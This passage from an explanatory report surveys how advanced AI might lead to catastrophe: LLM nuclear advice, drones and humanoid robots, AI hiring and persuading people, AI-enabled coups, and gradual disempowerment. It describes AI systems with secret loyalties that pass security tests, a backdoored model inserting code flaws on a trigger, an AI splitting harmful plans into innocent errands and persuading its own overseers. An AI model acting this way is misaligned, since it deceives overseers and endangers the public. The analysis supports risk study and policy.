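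The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of the escalation answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike about 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap could reflect real policy differences between the two countries.

The answers also varied between runs under identical conditions. They matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

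### From a game to a real crisis

None of these results shows how likely a model would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly. A model might also refuse in a real crisis, unless the military had trained it to answer.

Real advisers have choices that the tests left out. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models could not ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message to the other side. When the researchers repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined the listed options or added conditions to them.

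Comparisons with humans are also scarce. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so they cannot say whether experts would threaten nuclear force less often than models. They cite a 2024 study in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but the simulation had no nuclear options.

The instability of the models' advice is the finding most likely to carry over to real use, because it appeared in three studies with very different designs and doesn't depend on a game that rewards aggression. Its effect would depend on the people receiving the advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials could come to rely on AI so heavily that they follow its proposals with little thought, in effect handing it the decisions.

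### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially admit to having such weapons, and North Korea.

The United States and China made their first joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step.

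The statement includes no inspections or penalties, and foreign inspectors would find it much harder to check software in a command bunker than to count missiles. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could keep the promise while using AI to judge whether an attack was under way, rank the possible responses and recommend one, as long as a person approved the response. The statement doesn't cover AI-assisted strikes on an opponent's nuclear forces or cyberattacks on its command systems either.

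American policy had already gone further in 2022, when the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. That promise would cover the assessment stage, where Petrov made his judgement, but it doesn't specify how much time or evidence the human must have.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) urges every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews that account for AI. In these reviews, a government searches its own systems for ways that a mistake, a false warning or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. One useful test would be to replay the 1983 alarm and see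 whether duty officers could still get the radar data separately, and how many minutes they would have to look at it.

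## Humanoid robots, drones and autonomous weapons

In most of the pathways described so far, an AI system would have to hire or deceive people, or take over networked equipment, to get physical work done. Robots could do that work instead. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people and can work in places built for them, while industrial robots are mostly mechanical arms fixed to a factory floor. Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry explosives. Drones already kill many people and industrial robots build most cars, but humanoids have so far done little fighting and little useful work.

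### Humanoid robots

Estimates of how many humanoids companies supplied in 2025 range from about 7,000 to 18,000. The research firm IDC gives the highest figure (CGTN, 2026), followed by Counterpoint Research in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and Omdia, another firm, with 13,000 (TechNode, 2026). The lowest figure, reported in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, is from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body whose count excludes consumer and military models.

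Shipments of humanoid robots rose sharply in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half and expected over 50,000 for the year. The total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Bank of America had forecast 90,000, which would require about 52,000 in the last three months.

Few of these robots work in factories. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, found that more than 70% had "industrial and commercial" uses, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that greet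 customers or perform for an audience.

Humanoid robot prices are falling quickly. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, cut the average price of its humanoids by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000). A system ready for factory work costs much more, at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (roughly $100,000 to $230,000), according to a study cited in Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*.

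Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, while factory shifts last eight to twelve hours, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. Swapping batteries would solve this in a factory, but a robot far from a charger would soon stop.

In the longest factory trials, robots have repeated one job for months. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a robot called Figure 02 loaded 90,000 metal parts in 11 months, working about 1,250 hours in total, or some 26 hours a week. In a Chinese workshop that makes wheel bearings, Kuavo robots succeed more than 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Another robot cut the time for a hole-tapping job from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9, according to its maker in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory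 floor* (2026).

Even with a 98% success rate, a robot that loads a part every 40 seconds would fail almost twice an hour. If it had a 98% chance of completing each step of a 50-step job, it would finish the job without an error only 36% of the time. A robot that works alone would have to notice and correct most of its mistakes, as people do.

Athletic performances reveal little about this kind of reliability. At a robot competition in Beijing in 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human. The best robot of the previous year took more than 20 seconds. But Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) quotes Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, who says picking up a Coke can is still very difficult for a robot. The article predicts that the remaining problems will take many years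 to solve, perhaps decades. Its scepticism about robots' ability to handle objects is well founded, although the sprint times show how fast a particular skill can improve.

### From 16,000 robots to 100 million

A robot army or workforce of world importance would need far more machines than companies make today. An annual output of 100 million humanoids would slightly exceed the number of cars, vans and lorries the world now makes in a year. Starting from the 16,000 humanoids of 2025, the number of doublings required is:

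n = log₂(100,000,000 / 16,000) ≈ 12.6

If production doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in 2038. Starting from the 50,000 forecast for 2026, it would reach that level in 2037, after 11 doublings. Which 2025 count is used matters little, because even the lowest, 7,000, adds only about one doubling.

The projection depends on output continuing to double every year for more than a decade. Output is on course to triple in 2026, and at that pace it would reach 100 million in about seven more years. But growing from a few thousand units is much easier than growing from tens of millions, when manufacturers would need enormous supplies of motors, magnets, batteries and chips, as well as buyers. IDC (2026) already expects slower growth, with shipments passing 510,000 a year by 2030, whereas doubling every year from 50,000 would give 800,000. If humanoid production grew by 11% a year, as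 installations of industrial robots did in 2025, it would take more than 80 years to reach 100 million.

### Industrial robots

Factories operated about 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. These machines are no use as soldiers, since most are fixed in place and work only on what a production line brings them.

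Humanoid robots matter to the extent that they replace human labour. The world's factories now have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, and South Korea's have 1,066, or about one for every nine employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). A specialised welding installation is also cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders, as Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) points out. Humanoids would mainly do the jobs between such machines that still require someone to walk over and pick something up.

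Vedomosti also describes Samsung's plan to fully or almost fully automate its factories by 2030, with AI agents supervising the robots. At Hyundai's advanced plant in Singapore, which opened in 2023, robots do about half of the tasks.

### Drones in Ukraine

Of these machines, only drones have a long record of killing. The war in Ukraine has made small racing-style drones a standard weapon. They cost about $500 each, and a pilot flies them by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025, roughly three times as many as in 2024. Russia also makes them in very large numbers. By early 2025, common estimates attributed around 70% of casualties on both sides to drones.

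Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming or hills cut the radio link to some, and others broke down or met bad weather. A typical drone carrying a small bomb can fly 10 to 20 kilometres on its battery. To avoid jamming, Ukraine and Russia also use drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, but the cable adds weight and can snag.

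Jamming has also encouraged the use of AI. In the most common form, a pilot chooses a target on the screen and software steers the drone towards it for the last few hundred metres, even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such a drone is not strictly an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses its target.

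Weapons that choose their own targets exist, but mostly for narrow purposes. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects. Recognising a radar signal is much easier than telling soldiers from civilians.

Drones that coordinate with each other are also in use, on a small scale. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets a group of drones coordinate when each one strikes. In 2025 people still authorised the attacks, and users normally flew three drones at a time, though the company had tested the software with up to 25.

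All these drones depend on a long supply chain and a large workforce. Chinese factories make many of the motors, batteries and electronics, so Chinese export controls can slow production on both sides. Crews have to charge the batteries, attach the explosives, update the software when the enemy changes its jamming, and drive everything to within range. An army also has to keep replacing its small attack drones, because each one destroys itself when it hits.

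### Swarms as weapons of mass killing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped make the 2017 campaign film *Slaughterbots*, argues that autonomy could turn small drones into weapons of mass destruction. Someone has to fire each rifle or fly each piloted drone, so killing on a large scale has required many people. If drones find their own targets, one person could launch as many as he could buy. The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn has likewise argued that large swarms of armed drones operating without human control should count as weapons of mass destruction.

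Many governments could afford enough drones to kill a million people. If 30% of drones reached a victim and each of those killed one person, a million deaths would require about 3.3 million drones, fewer than Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. At $500 each, they would cost about $1.7 billion. If 10,000 human pilots each made ten flights a day, the attack would take more than a month. Autonomous drones would need no pilots and could in principle all attack in a single day.

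Drones could also target specific people, unlike a virus or a nuclear bomb. A government might use them against one ethnic group or political movement while leaving buildings and its own supporters unharmed.

The history of genocide gives this argument some support. In 1994, killers in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. The organisers had to recruit or coerce well over 100,000 people to take part. Autonomous weapons could make such recruitment unnecessary.

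The practical objections to a mass drone attack are about delivery and defence. Small drones fly only 10 to 20 kilometres, so an attacker would have to bring millions of them close to the victims, along with thousands of tonnes of explosives. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries, an operation that took about a year and a half to prepare.

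Long-range drones do not need to be smuggled in, but they are larger, more expensive and easier to shoot down. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine. Ukraine's air force said it had stopped 747 of them, and the attack killed fewer than ten people. Russia was not trying to kill as many civilians as possible, and Ukraine had years of practice at air defence, so an attack meant to kill civilians in an unprepared city might do much more harm.

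People would also take cover. A kilogram of explosive can kill someone in the open but often won't get through a solid wall, and even nets stop some small drones. If one in five of the drones that arrived killed someone, a million deaths would require about 17 million drones, costing more than $8 billion. The losses in Ukraine fit this lower rate better. Both armies have used millions of drones, but most estimates put the number of soldiers killed by all weapons in the first four years of the war at several hundred thousand.

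A terrorist group could probably kill hundreds or thousands of people with a drone swarm, but would struggle to make or deliver enough drones to kill a million. A government could kill that many, particularly among people it already ruled, because its lorries could move freely and it could disarm the victims first. But it would also have many other methods, and the main advantage of drones would be that fewer people had to agree to the killing.

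### Robots and pathogens compared

Each robot must be built, powered and delivered, while a pathogen copies itself inside its victims. This difference affects all five tests except the quality of the evidence.

| Test | Contagious pathogen | Armed drones | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | From person to person, across borders | Only within range of a launch site | Only where someone delivers and powers them |
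| Speed | Weeks or months after release | Minutes to strike, months or years to stockpile | Years of production |
| People needed | Possibly a few skilled people | Factory workers, suppliers and drivers | Factory workers, suppliers and repairers |
| Defence and recovery | Isolation and vaccines | Jamming, interception and shelter | Cutting off power, parts or control signals |
| Evidence | Natural pandemics, but no engineered one | Heavy use in war, but no mass killing by swarm | Factory trials, but no record of combat on a large scale |

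An unchecked virus could infect 100 million people within months, at no extra cost to the attacker. Building that many humanoid robots would take years, and manufacturers would have to buy every motor and battery. A drone attack ends when the drones run out, unless factories can replace them.

Robots have one advantage over an epidemic as a means of extinction. An epidemic slows as its potential victims become fewer and farther apart, and it may never reach an isolated island, whereas robots could keep searching for survivors. But they would need power, repairs and replacements for years after most of the people who now provide them had died.

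### Replacing workers

Robots matter mainly because they could end an AI system's dependence on people. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose electricity, so RAND's researchers made the ability to survive without human maintenance a condition for extinction. While it depends on people, even an AI with no concern for human life has a reason to keep many of them alive and cooperative.

Power stations show how much work robots would have to take over from people. A large nuclear plant employs several hundred people, who inspect pipes, replace pumps and respond to unexpected faults. Outside the plant, other people make spare parts and repair power lines and roads. Today's humanoids can load a machine that technicians have set up for them, but they can't do this range of work. Lou Lingtong, whose company makes robots for garment factories, told Xinhua that they can do individual processes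 well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

An AI would not have to maintain the entire human economy, however. It could do without farms, hospitals and schools, and might need only some data centres and solar farms, and the industries that supply them. Existing stocks of equipment could last for years.

Computer chips would be the hardest part to replace. The most advanced machines for making them have more than 100,000 components and come from a single Dutch company, ASML, which relies on thousands of suppliers. An AI without people would have to keep that network going, design a simpler one, or manage with its existing chips until they failed.

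### Replacing soldiers

Rulers have always needed soldiers who will carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but the special forces they relied on did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots would obey whoever controlled their software, which is one reason researchers worry about AI-assisted coups.

These robots would not have to look human. Drones could watch a city and attack anyone who left home, and armed vehicles on wheels or tracks could hold the roads. Ukraine already uses ground robots, mainly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. In July 2025 one of its brigades claimed that ground robots and drones had captured Russian soldiers without any infantry. Searching buildings and making arrests would be harder, and machines that can climb stairs and open doors would help a dictator most with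 those tasks.

A robot army would still need people to charge, repair and supply it, and they could refuse. But it would need far fewer people than an ordinary army, so a ruler could choose them for loyalty and watch them closely. Central control would also allow someone who broke into the software to turn the whole force against its owner or switch it off.

Tens of thousands of robots might be enough to help a small group hold a capital. The 100 million in the earlier calculation would be needed only to replace a large part of the world's labour.

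### Robots that build robots

The timetable could shorten if robots took over making robots, because each new robot would add to the workforce and could speed up production of the next ones. Tesla and Figure AI already plan production lines that use robots, according to Counterpoint Research.

The speed of this loop depends on how much work a robot can do in a year and how much work it takes to build one. Suppose building a robot takes 4,000 hours of robot labour, including the work on its parts and its share of the work on mines and factories. If each robot works 4,000 hours a year, the fleet doubles in a year. At the pace of Figure 02, which worked 1,250 hours in 11 months, doubling would take almost three years, even if the robot could do every job involved.

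A robot must also last long enough to make its replacement. The number of robots each one builds before it wears out is like R, the reproduction number, in an epidemic. If that number is below 1, the fleet shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, published estimates for what they call an industrial explosion. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories using today's physical technology could then copy themselves about once a year. They think later technology, on the scale of the nanomachines Drexler imagined, might copy itself in days or weeks. These estimates assume that AI can already do all mental work, including designing and managing the factories.

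Some people in the industry expect the first step very soon. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues in Hindustan Times that a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself in less than two years. The article cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one reason for optimism about the software, because the model can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm even though OpenAI did not design it for robotics.

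Assembly is only the last stage of production, though. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build industrial robots for more than 20 years without setting off runaway growth in production, because people and other companies still supply the materials and parts. City News Service reports that even in car factories, humanoids are not expected to take on wiring, welding or painting for at least another eight years.

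The work that still requires people can limit how many robots get made. If robots took over 90% of the labour of making robots and the number of human workers stayed the same, output could rise at most tenfold, because people would still have to do the other 10%. At 99%, the limit would be a hundredfold. The feedback loop of robots building robots therefore stays weak until robots can do almost every job in the chain, including repairs after unexpected breakdowns.

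Davidson and Hadshar's one-year doubling time seems possible for a mature system but much too fast for today's robots. Even at that speed, a fleet of 500,000 would need almost eight years to reach 100 million. Governments would have time to notice such growth, but they might welcome it because every doubling would bring cheaper goods and a stronger army.

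## Persuasion, seizure of power and gradual displacement

Advanced AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways that don't require a new weapon. An AI system without robots could get people to do its physical work, and those people might never learn what they were helping with. People could also use AI to seize a government, or hand over so much work to AI that they lose control of their own institutions.

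### People as the hands of an AI

AI agents can already hire people. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, agents search profiles, post tasks and pay for finished work. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported in February that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

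The platform reported more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but sign-ups are a poor guide to how many people would do a job. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed over 70,000 members, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 post office errand attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it.

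Paid helpers can do great harm if they misunderstand the task. In February 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were filming a prank show, and men posing as producers had paid them for similar pranks for weeks. But the men had to supply the poison, and someone had to know how to make it. An AI could split a plan into errands that look harmless, but the hardest parts of making a weapon need skilled people, who are more likely to recognise what they are making.

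### How well AI persuades

To get help from people who know what they are doing, an AI would have to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 online participants.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

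| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

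The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims changed opinions more, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

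In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI models nor the human persuaders detectably affected a new decision about donating.

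The study did not test whether AI can persuade people to help cause mass harm. The participants had agreed to paid conversations, and they risked at most £1 on a cause that few people object to. An accomplice to mass murder would have to break the law, keep a secret and overcome strong moral objections, probably for months.

An AI recruiting human helpers doesn't need to persuade the average person. Suppose it contacts 50 million people and one in a million agrees to help. It would have 50 recruits, but if one in 10,000 reported the conversation, the police would have 5,000 reports. Choosing targets carefully would reduce the number of reports. In December 2021 a man with a crossbow broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot that had encouraged him. He was mentally ill and already had violent plans, so the case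 is better evidence that a chatbot can reinforce an intention than that it can create one.

Persuasion is more likely to contribute to catastrophe through politics, where a small change in opinion can decide a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to whoever can afford the most persuasive AI, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also note that an AI with harmful goals could try to persuade the people responsible for checking it.

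### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who seizes a government needs cooperation from officials and workers as well as obedient soldiers. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Many civil servants refused to obey him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down transport and power. Kapp gave up after four days.

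In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in four main steps that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy.

1. AI becomes able to do the work of officials, soldiers, programmers and strategists at least as well as people.
2. A few people control the most capable systems, for example because they run a leading AI company, a government or an army.
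3. They use this control to gain a loyal AI workforce or abilities that nobody else has.
4. They take power with military force or by dismantling legal checks, and no longer need the people who might have refused to help.

The third step could happen in several ways. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that appear to serve their buyers but are secretly loyal to him. Military robots with the same secret loyalty could pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons and influence the public.

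Plotters would need to control only some of a country's AI systems. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. It also seems technically possible to train AI systems to have hidden loyalties. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, although a loyalty that survived years of varied use would be much harder to build.

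The first step is the hardest, because a coup can still fail if AI replaces most workers but not the few who run the central bank or the power grid. Rival companies, government departments or foreign states might also have AI of similar ability. And openly replacing an army or a civil service would take time, during which legislators and courts could object.

The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for an AI with its own goals to take power instead, because the plotters could not easily use other people to control it. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones could go ahead and lose control to the AI.

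Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies train their models to refuse to help with a coup, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. These measures would partly restore an old check on coups, the plotter's need for cooperation from people he doesn't control.

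A coup in one country would become a catastrophe if the new rulers killed on a huge scale, as several twentieth-century dictatorships did, or used AI to make their rule permanent across much of the world. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence for this route is mostly historical analogy and reasoning about future abilities.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in six claims.

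1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both forms of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
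5. The systems affect each other, so a loss of human influence in one can spread.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to survive.

The second claim matters most, because it explains why voting and consumer choice might not be enough. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses serve ordinary people largely because those people earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate the public and listen to it. Harmful ideologies have also needed living people to spread them, so those that destroyed their followers tended to die out, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

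States that live on oil revenue provide some evidence of how wealth from AI might affect governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Norway, however, has remained democratic. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so a country's existing institutions may affect how it handles wealth from AI.

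Competition would drive gradual displacement. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals.

The loss of human influence might at first look like prosperity. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the share that people direct fell from 90% to 2%, people would direct more than twice as many resources as before but have little say over the economy as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

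### Who would lose power

Davidson, who studies coups, doubts that everyone would gradually lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, the income will go to the owners of companies and machines, who are people. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. He therefore expects a small group of people to hold great power.

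This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but people who own nothing can take little comfort from it. Ownership also depends on courts and police continuing to enforce it, and taxation depends on a government that still cares about its citizens.

Davidson also asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power when truthful AI advisers could warn them. One possible answer is that rulers can keep formal power after losing real power, as the British monarch has. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so the comparison does not show that rulers lose power without noticing.

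He adds that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if it shared their aims and was more competent. He also expects society to have time to respond, because the problems would emerge slowly. He guesses that a future where researchers solve the technical problem of alignment (making AI do what people intend) but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

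Having time to respond to gradual displacement helps only if some institution can still act. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit criticizes a "shell game" in which people expect one system to fix the problems in another. For example, they might expect the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on income from a government that no longer depended on their work.

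*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* raises the further objection that people already lack this kind of control. Even in a democracy, a majority can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre. But legal limits on what a majority can do are different from losing the bargaining power that comes from work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios leave out conflict because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows it, such as organised opposition. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could by itself cause upheaval, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. His criticism makes a slide without conflict less believable, but it does not show who would win. Strikes, for instance, lose their force once employers no longer need the strikers.

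The case is therefore much stronger for most people losing influence than for everyone losing it.

### Why these routes are hard to picture

AI-driven persuasion and coups could be harder to see than the patients of an epidemic or the explosions of a nuclear war. A persuasion campaign might consist of millions of private conversations, none of which looks dangerous. A coup has identifiable plotters and may end with soldiers in the streets, but if it relied on AI, the decisive step could be a hidden change to a model's training, made long beforehand.

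Gradual disempowerment has no villain. Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies that someone is making a threat, which isn't true of some AI risks. When many people and AI systems interact, the resulting harm may be impossible to trace to any one of them.

There may be no obvious moment of loss either. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so workers could be earning more than ever shortly before they lose their economic influence. To detect the change earlier, the researchers suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision.

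Some gradual scenarios end in a visible disaster. Jedlička describes one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly weaken society until it collapses. A photograph could show the collapse, but not the years of smaller harms that caused it.

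## How the routes compare

No route to catastrophe ranks worst on all five tests. The last row of the table covers powerful greenhouse gases, which RAND's researchers studied alongside pathogens and nuclear weapons.

| Route | Spread | Speed | People needed | Defence and recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious pathogen | Very wide: infected people carry it | Fast: weeks to months | Few: perhaps a small skilled team | Partial: isolation helps early, vaccines come late | Fair: natural pandemics, but no engineered one |
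| Self-replicating nanomachines | Very wide in theory: they feed on living matter | Unknown: hours to years in calculations | Few after release, many to develop them | Unknown: heat might give a warning, but nobody has tested a defence | Very weak: nobody has built one |
| Attack on infrastructure | Regional: a grid has borders | Fast: minutes to fail, weeks to kill many | Few: AI could do most of the work | Good: manual control and outside help, unless equipment burns out | Good for small attacks, none for mass death |
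| Nuclear escalation | Global: smoke and famine | Very fast: under an hour to strike | Few: leaders and crews already in place | Good before launch, poor after it | Good on false alarms, weak on AI's part in them |
| Armed drones and robots | Limited: someone must deliver and power them | Fast to strike, slow to stockpile | Many: makers, suppliers, drivers | Fair: jamming, interception, shelter | Good on war, none on mass killing by swarm |
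| AI-enabled coup | One country at first | Slow to prepare, fast to finish | Few: AI replaces those who might refuse | Poor once complete: refusal no longer matters | Weak: past coups without AI |
| Gradual displacement | Global: competition pushes every country | Slow: years or decades | Many, but none need intend harm | Uncertain: time to act, but weakening institutions | Weak: oil states and reasoning |
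| Powerful greenhouse gases | Global: they mix through the air | Slow: years to make, longer to heat the planet | Many: a large chemical industry | Good before release, poor after it | Weak: calculation without a precedent |

Nuclear war and pathogens are the most serious routes to a million deaths, because nuclear weapons already exist and natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people. A cyberattack would probably kill that many only if relief efforts also failed, and a drone attack only if a government carried it out. Coups and gradual displacement could do comparable damage to society with few deaths at first. They would be hard to recover from because they take power away from the people who would have to undo the damage.

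For extinction, nuclear war moves down the list, and greenhouse gases, which hardly feature in most discussions of AI, move up.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They analyzed three scenarios, each built around one means of killing.

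If an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, billions of people might die, but some would survive. Even if the warheads hit the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Pathogens came closer to causing extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in about 1.6 million. RAND's researchers thought someone could probably reach nearly 100% lethality by combining several pathogens. But isolated communities would close themselves off, and the attacker would have to find another way to kill them.

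Recovery would be harder than the figure of 800,000 survivors suggests. Only one person in 10,000 would survive, so a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none. The survivors would also be less able to withstand the next disaster, as RAND's researchers acknowledge in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The researchers add that an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on places a disease had missed.

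Vermeer's article calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat". The report is more cautious. Its authors could not rule out the scenario as an extinction risk, but could not determine whether it was a likely one.

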